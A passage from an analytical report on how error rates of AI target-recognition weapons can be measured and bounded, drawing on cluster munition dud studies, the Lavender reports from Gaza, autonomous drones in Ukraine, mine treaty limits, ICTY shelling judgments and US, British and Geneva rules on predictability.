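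None of the radar results measures the rate of false engagements. Shaya's 40 vehicle types are all civilian, so mistaking one model of bus for another counts as an error, although no weapon would attack either. MSTAR's ten vehicles are all military, so testing a network on them can't measure how often it would mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one. A network with 22.8% accuracy could have a high or low rate of wrongful attacks, depending on which vehicles it confuses.

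The experiment with incomplete files gives some idea of the danger. If a munition's files covered 30 vehicle types, ten of them military, and it assigned 89.5% of unfamiliar civilian vehicles evenly across those types, it would label about 30% of those vehicles military. A high score threshold might prevent many of the attacks, since Shaya counted the labels the networks chose, whatever their scores, but Simpson's account is a reason not to rely on this.

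The number of places matters as well as the number of vehicles. Shaya's 77,791 test images came from only three new scenes, and everything photographed in one scene shares the same ground and surroundings. Suppose a recogniser stayed below its promised ceiling in three new regions picked at random. Testers could then claim, with 95% confidence, only that it would exceed the ceiling in no more than 63% of such regions. To reduce that figure to 10%, they would need 29 regions without a failure, each with enough vehicles to check the ceiling.

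None of these experiments included an opponent who studies the weapon and adapts, and a random sample of regions would not include one either. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian company that builds partly autonomous drones, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front, "because they are all still camouflaged".

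## Records from war: promised and observed failure rates

Makers of submunitions have long faced the question of whether failure rates measured in tests match those in war. A submunition, or bomblet, is a small explosive charge that a shell, rocket or bomb scatters over a wide area with dozens or hundreds of others. The carrier and its bomblets make up a cluster munition. A bomblet that fails to explode is a dud, and it can lie in a field for years until someone steps on it. These weapons did not use machine learning, but governments stated what share of bomblets would be duds, and people clearing battlefields could compare that figure with what they found.

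### The 1% goal

Manufacturers make munitions in batches called lots. Testers fire a sample from each lot and count the duds, and the armed forces accept the lot if the sample meets the requirement. They later test samples from storage to see whether age has made the munitions less reliable. In January 2001, the US defence secretary, William Cohen, set a goal that submunitions bought in future, but not those already in the stockpile, should work 99% of the time.

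In 2004, the Pentagon asked its technology advisers for a methodologically sound assessment of how often American munitions failed in combat. After a year of briefings from laboratories, manufacturers and officers, the Defense Science Board's *Munitions System Reliability* (2005) concluded that there was no systematic way to determine this. The data were inconsistent, largely anecdotal and often from questionable sources. The board could say only that conventional munitions typically work 95% to 99% of the time, and that submunitions reportedly fail up to 10% of the time, perhaps considerably more on sand or snow.

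The board explained why failure rates should be higher in combat than in tests. Testers usually fired stored munitions onto ground that suited the munitions, such as hard desert soil. In war, the terrain varies, as do a munition's age, storage, speed and angle of impact. Nobody routinely recorded where duds lay during combat, and impressions were unreliable because a few duds in a town attract attention while many in an empty valley may go unnoticed.

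The 1% goal may have discouraged testing outside proving grounds. Officials judged compliance by lot tests, so anyone who tested bomblets in mud or forest risked producing a higher failure rate that others could mistake for a breach of the goal. The Defense Science Board found no statistically significant data from outside proving grounds and no effort to collect any. A ceiling on a learned weapon's error rate could likewise discourage makers from testing in conditions such as snow, where the rate is likely to be higher.

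A rocket launcher that fires 12 rockets releases 7,728 bomblets, so meeting the 1% goal would still have left about 77 duds on the ground. At 5%, which the board thought more probable, six launchers each firing twice would leave more than 4,600, and a 300-person unit would need about five years to clear them.

### The M85 in Lebanon

The M85 is an Israeli bomblet with a self-destruct device meant to set it off if it does not explode on impact. Many people considered it the most reliable bomblet of its type. Its makers and several governments said that fewer than 1% became duds. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared such claims with tests in Norway and with the remains of Israeli strikes in southern Lebanon during the 2006 war.

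| Origin of the figure | Dud rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Makers and several governments | Under 1% | Tests, mostly unpublished |
| British planning for Iraq, 2003 | 0.74% | Acceptance tests |
| British stock fired in Norway, 2005 | 2.3% | Test firings |
| Norwegian stock, 2006 | 1.11% | 104 duds among 9,408 bomblets |
| Southern Iraq, 2003 | 4–8% | Recollections of two to four duds per shell |
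| Three sites in Lebanon, 2006 | 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% | 42 duds among at most 392 bomblets |

The Norwegian test of 2006 was large and careful, with sensors that recorded the time and place of every explosion. If the bomblets are treated as independent trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.3% with 95% confidence. The 49 bomblets in a shell share its spin and flight, so they were not fully independent, but even if they always worked or failed together, the limit would be below 4%. The pooled failure rate at the three Lebanese sites was about 11%, so chance in the test cannot explain the gap.

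Israel did not release its firing records, which some people argued were necessary to calculate a dud rate. King and colleagues worked out the number of bomblets from the debris by counting empty shells, base parts and craters, then multiplying the number of shells by 49. To count the duds, a clearance team searched the surface and used detectors to a depth of 20 centimetres. The researchers added duds that others had already removed, if they could confirm where each had been, and one that had exploded and killed a goat.

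Where the evidence was ambiguous, they usually chose the lower rate. At one site they based the rate on four shells, though they thought three more likely. Using three would have raised the rate from 9.6% to about 13%. They also left out shells that had failed to open properly. At another site, three such shells left 43 duds, and including them would have raised the rate from 12.2% to 25%. Leaving them out makes sense for judging the bomblet's fuze, but a farmer is at risk from the duds of every shell. Anyone setting a bound for a learned weapon must likewise choose whether it covers the recogniser alone or the whole weapon, including its navigation and crew.

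The choice of sites biased the result upwards. Clearance workers knew about a strike because someone had found unexploded bomblets there, so shells that left no duds would not have been recorded. If the true dud rate were 1%, about 61% of shells would leave no duds, and the other 39% would have an average dud rate of about 2.6%. This bias could therefore make a 1% rate look like 2.6%, but not like 10%.

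Three sites is a small sample, and the researchers did not claim to have found the average failure rate for all M85s fired in Lebanon. At three other sites they could establish only that the rate was above 1%. A clearance organisation estimated 1.5% to 3% at another site, but it had searched only part of the area and expected to find more duds. One of the study's publishers, Norwegian People's Aid, was campaigning for the ban on cluster munitions that many states agreed in 2008. However, the study gives the counts and exclusions for each site, which is more than most makers published about their tests.

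### Which failures to count

Some manufacturers and governments preferred a "hazardous dud rate", which counts only duds whose fuzes have armed. The M85's maker put this rate at 0.06%. If only one dud in ten was armed, a type of bomblet could meet a limit measured this way and still leave ten times as many duds as the limit seemed to allow.

The Norwegian military tested whether unarmed duds were safe by putting them in cement mixers to imitate rough handling and transport. Of 93 M85 duds, 18 exploded. The 0.06% figure was doubtful even if only armed duds are counted, because the Norwegian firings left nine armed duds among 9,408 bomblets, or about 0.1%. In Lebanon, roughly half the duds were armed, which implies that about 5% of the bomblets became armed duds.

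Failures in Lebanon differed from those in the test in kind as well as frequency. Unarmed duds were about five times as common in Lebanon, but armed duds were about 50 times as common. An armed dud means that both the impact fuze and the self-destruct device have failed. On Norway's flat, hard gravel, the impact fuze nearly always worked, so a large test of the bomblet tested only 35 self-destruct devices, nine of which failed.

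The researchers examined the failed bomblets but could not say exactly why the rate was so high. Soft ground was an unlikely cause because the ground in Lebanon was mostly hard. The weather was also good, and the gun crews were under little stress. Faster spin from stronger propellant charges may have contributed. In Norway, the dud rate rose from 0.92% to 1.47% when the gunners used a stronger charge, and Israeli guns could fire even stronger ones. The Israeli bomblets were also six or seven years older, though King and colleagues doubted that this mattered much. Several conditions changed at once, as in the Air Force's trial of its target recogniser.

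Governments did not always attach conditions to their promises. In 2004, Norway told other states that its 1% limit would apply whatever the climate or terrain. Britain later pooled its 2.3% test result with its 0.74% acceptance result and announced an overall failure rate of 1.9%, an average that depended on how many bomblets it had fired in each test.

A low promised failure rate can also change how people use a weapon. King and colleagues cite Human Rights Watch, which found that the promise of few duds had led British forces in Iraq to take less care with the M85. The same could happen with a weapon that uses a recogniser if commanders treat a low error rate as a reason to launch it near civilians.

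### From fuzes to recognisers

The Defense Science Board argued that if faulty recognition software picks the wrong target, the effect on the mission may be roughly the same as a fuze malfunction. It also expected misidentification to become the main reliability problem of the next generation of smart munitions, once engineers had made fuzes cheap and dependable.

The M85 is good evidence that a large, well-run test can support a bound that fails badly in the field. It isn't evidence that error rates generally rise tenfold in war, because that increase reflects the mechanics of one bomblet, whose ribbon can tear and whose parts can bend as it leaves a spinning shell. A recogniser's software doesn't corrode or bend, though its camera can. Testers can also rerun the software on the same images as often as they like, whereas they can test each bomblet only once.

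In other respects a recogniser is harder to assess, because a munition that attacks the wrong vehicle destroys much of the evidence. A dud stays where it fell, and an engineer can take it apart and find a bent pin.

The number of trials is also harder to recover for a loitering munition. Each M85 shell held 49 bomblets, so researchers could estimate how many had landed by counting shells. Nobody can estimate from debris how many civilian vehicles a loitering munition flew past before it attacked one. If its maker promised an error rate per civilian vehicle seen, only recordings from the flight could show whether the weapon met that rate.

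A damaged fuze usually affects one bomblet, whereas all copies of a recogniser share its faults. An enemy who discovers a fault in the recogniser can exploit it, but can do little to damage the fuzes of incoming bomblets.

### Lavender's 90%

The best-known error rate for a learned targeting system in a recent war comes from Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an article in the Israeli magazine +972, reported that an AI system of that name had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants whom the army could kill. Lavender is not a weapon, because it recommends people as targets but launches nothing. It is relevant here because officers reportedly used an accuracy figure to decide how far to trust it.

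According to the article's text, reposted by iSideWith, the army at first used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets by hand and found that it had correctly identified people's affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. About two weeks into the war, the army approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists. An intelligence source quoted by Longreads (2024) said that staff typically spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the person was male. That check could reveal a mistake only when the system had marked a woman.

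The account relies on six intelligence officers. The Israeli military denies using AI to identify terrorists and says it reviews targets carefully before strikes, according to Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a summary of CNN's coverage. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the evidence points to the army using AI more for speed than for accuracy.

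If the account is right, the staff checked a random sample of the system's actual output during the war, which is closer to representative testing than firing bomblets onto flat gravel. The sample size was not a serious weakness. If they checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate would be about 13%.

A bigger problem is that the staff counted affiliation with Hamas, which does not make someone a lawful target, since Hamas also governed Gaza and employed civilians. Longreads quotes the article as saying that the system sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups. The staff also had to decide who was really affiliated, presumably using intelligence much like the system's own. If a phone had passed from a fighter to his cousin and the records did not show it, a check against those records would wrongly confirm the cousin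 as affiliated.

The 10% is also a share of the people marked, so it rises as real targets become rarer, as does the share of a munition's attacks that are wrong. If a system marks 27,000 of 30,000 members and 3,000 other people, a tenth of its targets are wrong. If the number of members fell to 10,000 and the system's error rates stayed the same, about a quarter of its targets would be wrong.

No report gives a confidence level for the figure or the period for which it was meant to be valid. The army reportedly gave its approval early in the war. The fighting later displaced much of the population, which could have changed both the data and what they meant. Checking a new sample every week would have shown whether accuracy was falling, but the published accounts do not mention such checks.

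The 10% error rate also does not measure civilian deaths. According to The Conversation, +972 also described a system that alerted the army when marked men returned home, often to their families. A strike on a correctly identified fighter could therefore kill his children without counting as an error. At that rate, about 1,000 of every 10,000 people marked would be marked wrongly. The reports do not explain why the army considered this acceptable.

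### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

There are fewer public records for weapons that choose their own targets. In June 2026, news reports disclosed a Ukrainian test from about two years earlier. Drawing on New Scientist and Ars Technica, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that ten autonomous drones struck a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people to die this way. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. He said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

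That claim is about predictability, but the predictability depends little on the recogniser. If the drones kill everything in an area, a commander can foresee the result only by knowing who is there. The safeguard is then choosing an area without civilians, as with a minefield. The account doesn't include what each of the ten drones hit or whether any attacked the wrong thing, so it provides no error rate.

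On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August that AI alone had guided one of the drones. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes the deaths as the first of this kind among civilians that Ukraine has documented.

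Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence in a detailed account of the newspaper's report. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group of about six was transmitting radio signals. Each carried a small Nvidia computer. Ukrainian experts could tell from the software what kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise. They believe an operator programmed it to fly to the petrol station and pick out something to hit there, such as a propane tank.

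The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, but the newspaper's reporters saw two other drones and photographed the computers inside. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, so the case that it was autonomous depends partly on its resemblance to the others.

The recogniser may also not have made a mistake. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target, scattering fragments. That looks more like a failure of navigation or control, so a bound that counted only misidentified targets would exclude it, even though three people died. Had the drone reached a propane tank, the recogniser would have worked as its developers intended, but the petrol station may not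 have been a lawful target. If it was not, the people who chose it would be responsible for a false engagement that no improvement in recognition could have prevented.

None of these reports gives an error rate for the Russian drones or the Ukrainian ones. According to Meduza, Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Ukraine has been testing its own in Russian-annexed Crimea, where no deaths from them have been reported. The lack of reported deaths is weak evidence of accuracy, because nobody has said how many drones flew or what they encountered.

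Without antennas, the drones cannot transmit the images on which they based their attacks, which makes the record harder to complete. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that when a mission is jammed, no one can verify what the drones saw or targeted, even afterwards. Much of what investigators learned in Zaporizhzhia came from drones that failed to explode and stayed largely intact. The software on these drones showed which kinds of object the developers had trained them to attack, but not how often they would mistake something else for one of those objects.

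## Failure rates and dispersion in treaties and court rulings

International law already sets failure rates for one type of weapon, and judges have had to decide what the scatter of rockets and shells proved about an attack. None of these weapons used machine learning, but the lawyers had to settle what limit was acceptable and what evidence supported it.

### Mines that must destroy themselves

Aircraft and artillery can scatter anti-personnel mines over ground that nobody then fences or marks. In 1996, states agreed on limits for such mines in the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which diplomats now discuss autonomous weapons. Armed forces may use remotely delivered anti-personnel mines only if the mines meet two limits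 in a technical annex:

- No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
- No more than one activated mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days. To achieve this, each mine needs a back-up that disables it for good, for example when its battery runs out.

The same limits apply to mines laid by hand, unless soldiers fence, mark and monitor the area. If exactly 10% of a batch remains after 30 days, and none of those mines self-destructs later, the back-up has to disable 99% of them.

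The annex specifies the failure, the rate and the time allowed, but not the confidence level, test method or conditions such as soil and temperature. The amount of testing needed depends heavily on these missing details. At 95% confidence, 29 mines that all self-destruct on time would support the 10% limit, but the one-in-a-thousand limit would take 2,995 mines, all of them inactive after 120 days. A maker could instead test the two mechanisms separately and assume that they fail independently. Then 29 tests of the self-destruct device and 299 of the back-up, all without a failure, would support the same limit with at least 90% confidence overall. The annex does not specify which calculation a state should use, but the second would be wrong if, say, cold weather both stopped the self-destruct device and slowed the draining of the battery.

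The mines must be "designed and constructed" to meet the limits, so a state whose mines stayed live in frozen ground could argue that it had designed them properly. The limits also cover only activated mines and leave out those that never armed, much as some makers left unarmed bomblets out of their "hazardous dud rates".

Checking compliance depends largely on states' own reports. The Protocol gives nobody the power to inspect or test mines. The United Nations treaty register lists 107 parties, which promise to consult one another about problems and to submit annual reports. The United Nations' *CCW Amended Protocol II Database* holds the reports submitted since 2006. A report may cover "any of" several matters, including steps taken to meet the technical requirements, so a state can fulfil the reporting duty without publishing a failure rate. On joining, states could also defer compliance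 for older mines for up to nine years after the Protocol took effect.

The Protocol therefore shows that states can agree on a statistical limit for a weapon, but it provides little evidence about whether they can enforce one. A mine that meets the limits can still be used unlawfully, because the Protocol separately bans indiscriminate use and requires feasible precautions to protect civilians.

### Why the cluster munition ban has no failure rate

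Before states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008, they disagreed over whether to restrict the weapons or ban them. Riordan's *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, an introductory note for the United Nations, describes the dispute. States that wanted to keep the weapons proposed reliability requirements, such as a failure rate below 1%, and argued that existing law already prohibited indiscriminate attacks. Supporters of a ban replied that combat hardly ever matches the perfect conditions of a test. Crews fire in haste or panic, and bomblets catch in foliage, land on soft soil or roofs, or have their fall cushioned by earlier explosions. Supporters also argued that existing law had not protected the hundreds of civilians killed and maimed in recent conflicts.

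The negotiating mandate left room for both positions. It called for a ban on cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", which could imply that others caused acceptable harm. At Dublin, Britain proposed a preamble about the suffering caused by "those cluster munitions that kill or maim", according to the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008). Ireland's version did not include the word "those". The same document lists 20 proposals to amend Article 2, which defines the weapons the treaty covers.

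By then, the war in Lebanon had weakened the case for a failure-rate test. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Cluster munitions*, a teaching text, explains that the burden of proof had shifted to states opposing a full ban, which had to show that some cluster munitions were not a humanitarian danger. It says the 2007 study of the M85 ended the argument for a technical solution by finding far more duds than promised.

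The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans cluster munitions regardless of how reliable they are. It exempts a small group based on their design. These munitions have fewer than ten submunitions, each weighing more than four kilograms and fitted with electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation devices. Riordan describes them as advanced weapons that sense and destroy armoured vehicles. The treaty also exempts smoke, flare and air-defence munitions.

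An inspector can count and weigh submunitions without firing any, and mud or snow does not affect the result. The limit on numbers also limits the harm when the failure rate is unknown. The rockets mentioned earlier carry 644 bomblets each, so a 1% failure rate would leave about six duds per rocket. A munition with nine submunitions would leave about one dud at a 10% failure rate, and could never leave more than nine. The equivalent for learned weapons would be a cap on how many an army may launch over an area. If each munition can attack only once, 20 munitions cannot make more than 20 false engagements, whatever the recogniser's error rate.

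But design features are only indirect evidence of safety. An electronic self-destruct device can still fail often, and the exemption sets no maximum failure rate. It also does not limit how often a submunition's sensor may pick the wrong vehicle, even though these submunitions find their own targets. The negotiators were mainly concerned with wide-area effects and unexploded remnants, so their choice does not show how they viewed error rates in target recognition.

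In 2011, some governments tried again to put a failure rate into a treaty. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel backed a draft protocol that would have let armed forces use cluster munitions that had a failure rate of 1% or less, or a single safeguard, according to the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) (2011). The M85 would presumably have qualified because of its self-destruct device, whatever its failure rate in Lebanon. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Bombs* (2011) reports that the draft failed on 25 November, after more than 50 states said there was no consensus for it. The Arms Control Association's *CCW Review Conference Fails to Reach Consensus on Weak Cluster Munitions Protocol* notes that the draft's core standards were weaker than existing American policy, which barred transfers of cluster munitions that failed more than 1% of the time.

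### Orkan rockets over Zagreb

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court in The Hague, had to judge how accurate the M-87 Orkan rocket was when forces of the breakaway Serb republic in Croatia fired it at Zagreb on 2 and 3 May 1995. The republic's president, Milan Martić, had ordered the attack. His defence argued that the city contained military targets, including the defence ministry and an airport.

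The ICTY's trial judgment in *Prosecutor v. Milan Martić* (2007) describes the Orkan as an unguided rocket with a maximum range of 50 kilometres. Each warhead held 288 bomblets and released them 800 to 1,000 metres above the ground. The bomblets spread over about two hectares, and each threw out 420 steel pellets that could kill at ten metres. At maximum range, the warhead could open about 1,000 metres from the intended point in any direction. The crews had fired from 47 to 51 kilometres away.

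The ICTY trial judges concluded that a rocket of this kind, fired from that distance, could not hit a chosen target. They therefore considered it irrelevant whether Zagreb contained military targets.

Simple geometry supports them. Jožef Poje, an artillery expert, calculated from the rocket's firing tables that at 49 kilometres the rockets would open within an ellipse with semi-axes of 972 and 1,032 metres, an area of about 3.2 square kilometres. A witness put the defence ministry complex at 300 by 400 metres, which is about 4% of that area. Rockets aimed at the ministry would cluster somewhat towards the middle, so more than 4% might open above it, but most would still open over other parts of the city.

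In the appeal in the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Milan Martić* (2008), the defence argued that the Orkan was precise even at long range. It cited a memorandum by United Nations military observers that gave a typical dispersion ellipse of 180 by 165 metres. The judges objected that the memorandum, unlike Poje's detailed account of his method, did not explain how the figures were calculated, although dispersion depends on firing range.

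The appeal judges added that even the smaller ellipse would hardly make the trial judges' finding unreasonable. This is less convincing, because if 180 and 165 metres were the full length and width, the ellipse would fit inside the ministry complex, and a rocket that accurate could arguably hit the complex. The 1,000-metre figure supports the finding much better.

The appeal judges upheld the finding "in the circumstances of the case". The trial judgment had also called the Orkan an indiscriminate weapon without that qualification, but its calculation applies only to long-range fire. The same rocket might pass the test if it were fired from much closer at an isolated barracks.

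The dispersion figure also helped to convict Martić. The judges held that a court can infer a direct attack on civilians from the use of an indiscriminate weapon, and found that Martić knew what the rockets would do. His knowledge was beyond doubt by the second day, after news coverage of the first attack. A commander who knows that a weapon's recogniser has a high error rate in fog, and launches the weapon in fog over a busy road, might face a similar argument.

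### The 200-metre margin in Gotovina

In August 1995, Croatian forces under General Ante Gotovina shelled four Serb-held towns: Knin, Benkovac, Obrovac and Gračac. The trial judges had to decide whether the gunners had aimed at military targets and sometimes missed, or had fired at the towns as a whole. They measured the distance from each known impact to the nearest target they considered legitimate. They treated an impact within 200 metres as a shot at that target, and one farther away as evidence of an indiscriminate attack.

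Three witnesses had given the court figures for accuracy, as the appeal judgment, ICTY (2012), recounts:

| Witness | Weapon and range | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Konings, artillery expert | 155 mm gun at 14.5 km | Up to 55 m from causes within the gun and shell, plus 18–60 m for each outside factor, such as wind |
| Rajčić, Croatian artillery chief | 130 mm gun at 26 km | About 15 m along the axis and 70–75 m in distance |
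| Leslie, UN officer in Knin | 130 mm guns and BM-21 rocket launchers | A first shot within 400 m would be acceptable |

None of the witnesses suggested a margin of 200 metres. The trial judges set aside Leslie's figure, partly because it was unclear whether it allowed for the factors Konings had listed, but they did not account for those factors in their own margin either. They applied it to all four towns, although the ranges they had established differed by as much as eight kilometres, and to rocket launchers as well as guns, although two witnesses had said the rockets were less precise.

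The prosecution defended the margin as a generous maximum that favoured Gotovina. The appeal judges answered that the trial judges had not justified it that way. According to an official ICTY summary, the appeal judges unanimously found that the trial judges had derived the margin wrongly.

A reasoned margin was possible, but it would have been wide. Konings named four outside factors. At 60 metres each, with 55 metres for the gun and shell, the errors would total 295 metres if they all pushed the shell the same way. If they were independent, the usual method of taking the square root of the sum of their squares would give about 130 metres. Scaling these results in proportion from 14.5 to 26 kilometres gives about 530 and 240 metres. In this rough calculation, the choice of method matters as much as the measurements.

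The margin was also stated without the share of properly aimed shells that should land inside it. Suppose half of all shells land within 100 metres of the aim point, and misses follow the bell curve described earlier for circular error probable. About one shell in 16, or 50 out of 800, would then land more than 200 metres away without anyone having aimed at civilians. If half land within 67 metres instead, only one or two of the 800 would land that far away, so 50 would be very suspicious.

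The appeal judges disagreed about what should follow from the error. Gotovina's lawyers said that only 13 impacts would fall outside a 400-metre margin. The prosecution did not rebut this, but pointed out that some shells had landed 700 to 800 metres from any identified target. The majority held that, without a reliable margin, it could not rule out that every shell had been aimed at a lawful target, especially as the gunners might have been firing at moving military vehicles in Knin. It found the remaining evidence insufficient to prove unlawful shelling, and the tribunal acquitted Gotovina, with Judges Agius and Pocar dissenting.

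The appeal judges said they were examining the trial judges' reasoning and took no position on which ranges of error would be lawful in particular contexts, so the acquittal does not mean that a wide margin is lawful.

### From metres to error rates

The figures in these cases differ in what they measured and how well anyone had supported them.

| Figure | Quantity | Conditions | Evidence | Reason for the threshold |
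|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine limits: 10% and 0.1% | Share of activated mines still live | Time since laying only | States' own reports | States agreed on it |
| Orkan: about 1,000 m | Distance from the aim point | Maximum range | Firing tables explained by an expert | None needed, as the error far exceeded the target's size |
| Gotovina: 200 m | Distance from a lawful target | One margin for different weapons and ranges | Three witnesses, none of whom proposed 200 m | None given |

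Negotiators can set a threshold by agreement, as they did for mines, and it binds the states that accept it, whereas judges have to derive one from law and evidence. If a treaty capped wrongful attacks at 1%, a court could apply that limit without explaining why it was not 0.5%. Without such a treaty, a recogniser that attacked half of all civilian vehicles might be as easy to judge as the Orkan, but for one with an error rate near 1%, judges would have to justify a threshold, as the trial judges had to in *Gotovina*.

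Judges can also use a distance more easily than an error rate, because they can compare 1,000 metres with the size of a ministry. To work out what a 1% error rate meant for one attack, they would need to know how many civilian vehicles were on the road, which is much harder to establish afterwards than a gun's range.

Inferring a commander's intent from an error rate would be harder still. Suppose a group of munitions attacks ten of the 200 civilian vehicles it passes. If the true error rate were 1% and errors were independent, the chance of ten or more wrongful attacks would be about one in 25,000, and a prosecutor could argue that the commander must have set the munitions to attack civilians. But if all ten vehicles were the same model of tractor, a single fault in the recogniser could explain every attack. The court would need test results for that kind of tractor as well as the overall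 rate.

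## Defence rules and the Geneva drafting on predictability

Defence ministries and diplomats could spare future judges the difficulty that arose in *Gotovina* by stating how predictable a learned weapon must be. American and British rules require evidence that weapons behave as expected, but they set no general error rate. In Geneva in 2026, diplomats argued over whether to use the word "predictable" and whether to qualify it with an adverb.

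### American and British rules

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires testing, training and doctrine that together give "sufficient confidence" that an autonomous weapon will meet three requirements. The weapon must function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, or stop or ask an operator for further input. It must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

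The directive's requirement about adversaries goes further than the loitering munition's 1% bound, which excluded deception. A maker that had tested the munition only on undisguised vehicles could support the bound but would not have satisfied the directive. The directive's definition of failure covers human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations as well as coding errors, so a wrongful attack caused by an oddly placed tarpaulin would count as a failure.

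None of these requirements includes a figure. "Sufficient confidence" is a judgement by officials, unrelated to a 95% confidence level. "Minimise" sets no upper limit, so officials decide how many missed targets to accept in return for fewer wrongful attacks. Three senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. The deputy defence secretary can waive this approval in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review.

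The directive's requirements for software updates suit written rules better than learned behaviour. After a change, engineers must rerun earlier tests to check that critical safety features still work, and must identify any new operating states and any new transitions between states. An anti-radar munition has only a few states, such as searching, matching and diving. Retraining its recogniser may change which vehicles it attacks without changing those states. Rerunning the old test images shows whether the new network still gets them right, but it can miss errors on vehicles that those images did not include.

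The Pentagon has since issued guidance specifically on testing AI. A manual of December 2024 covers operational testing, in which military users try a system in realistic conditions, and a guidebook of February 2025 covers engineers' testing during development. Neither sets a single pass mark for all weapons, and one would make little sense for systems as different as a mine-hunting robot and a loitering munition. Each programme sets its own requirements, so the quality of the result depends heavily on who checks them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational test office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader.

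Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024. It implements the ethical principles that the ministry published in 2022, one of which is that AI systems must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". Under that principle, a system must perform as expected within "acceptable performance parameters", and its owners must keep reviewing those parameters, particularly when they use the system in a new context. The review requirement takes account of distribution shift. An error rate could be one of the parameters, so the directive allows for a probabilistic bound, but the ministry's own staff decide what is acceptable.

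### A safety standard that distrusts software failure rates

Directive 3000.09 refers designers to MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety. For hardware, the standard combines the severity of an accident with its probability, much as the matrix by Blanchard and colleagues does. In the standard's example probability levels, an "improbable" accident has less than a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

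Software gets different treatment. The standard calls determining the probability that a single software function will fail "difficult at best", and rules out basing the estimate on historical data, because most software is written for one application. Engineers instead consider how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has over the hardware. The combination determines how thoroughly they must examine the software:

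| Level | Work required | Risk if the team does not do it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
| 4 | Test safety | Low |

The standard ranks any accident that could kill someone as catastrophic, so the munition's software falls into level 1 if it can launch an attack that nobody can stop.

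This approach avoids the very many tests that Butler and Finelli calculated would be needed for very rare failures. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. For an ordinary program, reading the code is a good substitute, because an engineer can find a fault that tests would almost never trigger.

This discipline is a much weaker substitute when the software is a recogniser. The program that runs a neural network may be short and free of mistakes, but the fault that makes the munition attack tractors lies among millions of learned numbers that nobody can read. Analysing the requirements helps little, because they state only a goal. Engineers can extend the discipline to the training data by checking where the images came from and whether the labels are right, but these checks do not show how often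 the munition will attack a tractor at dusk.

The doubts raised in the standard are also weakest for a recogniser's most common errors, because a few hundred independent trials can support a 1% ceiling on an error rate if conditions stay the same. It would be reasonable to require both process checks for the software that steers and arms the munition and measured error rates for the part that recognises targets. A good result on one would not excuse a failure on the other.

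### Words that left the Geneva draft and came back

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. From 2024 it worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised between rounds of talks. The group had to draft elements of a possible instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be a treaty.

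An earlier version of the text called for the effects of these weapons to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". None of these four adjectives remained in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December. That version still called on states to ensure that the people responsible for a weapon could adequately anticipate and control its effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. It also prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require.

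The December text therefore kept predictability in the ICRC's broad sense, the outcome of switching the weapon on, but dropped most of the language on the narrow sense, how the weapon carries out its task. A commander could largely satisfy the text by sending a poorly understood munition over a small area that certainly contained no civilians.

Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that participants in a January meeting objected to the loss of agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. In March, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots argued in *Box IV* (2026) that people need these properties to understand a weapon's effects. The three terms were back in the text by the summer.

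| Draft | What it asked of the weapon |
|---|---|
| Earlier rolling text | Effects "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" |
| December 2025 | Effects that people can adequately anticipate and control |
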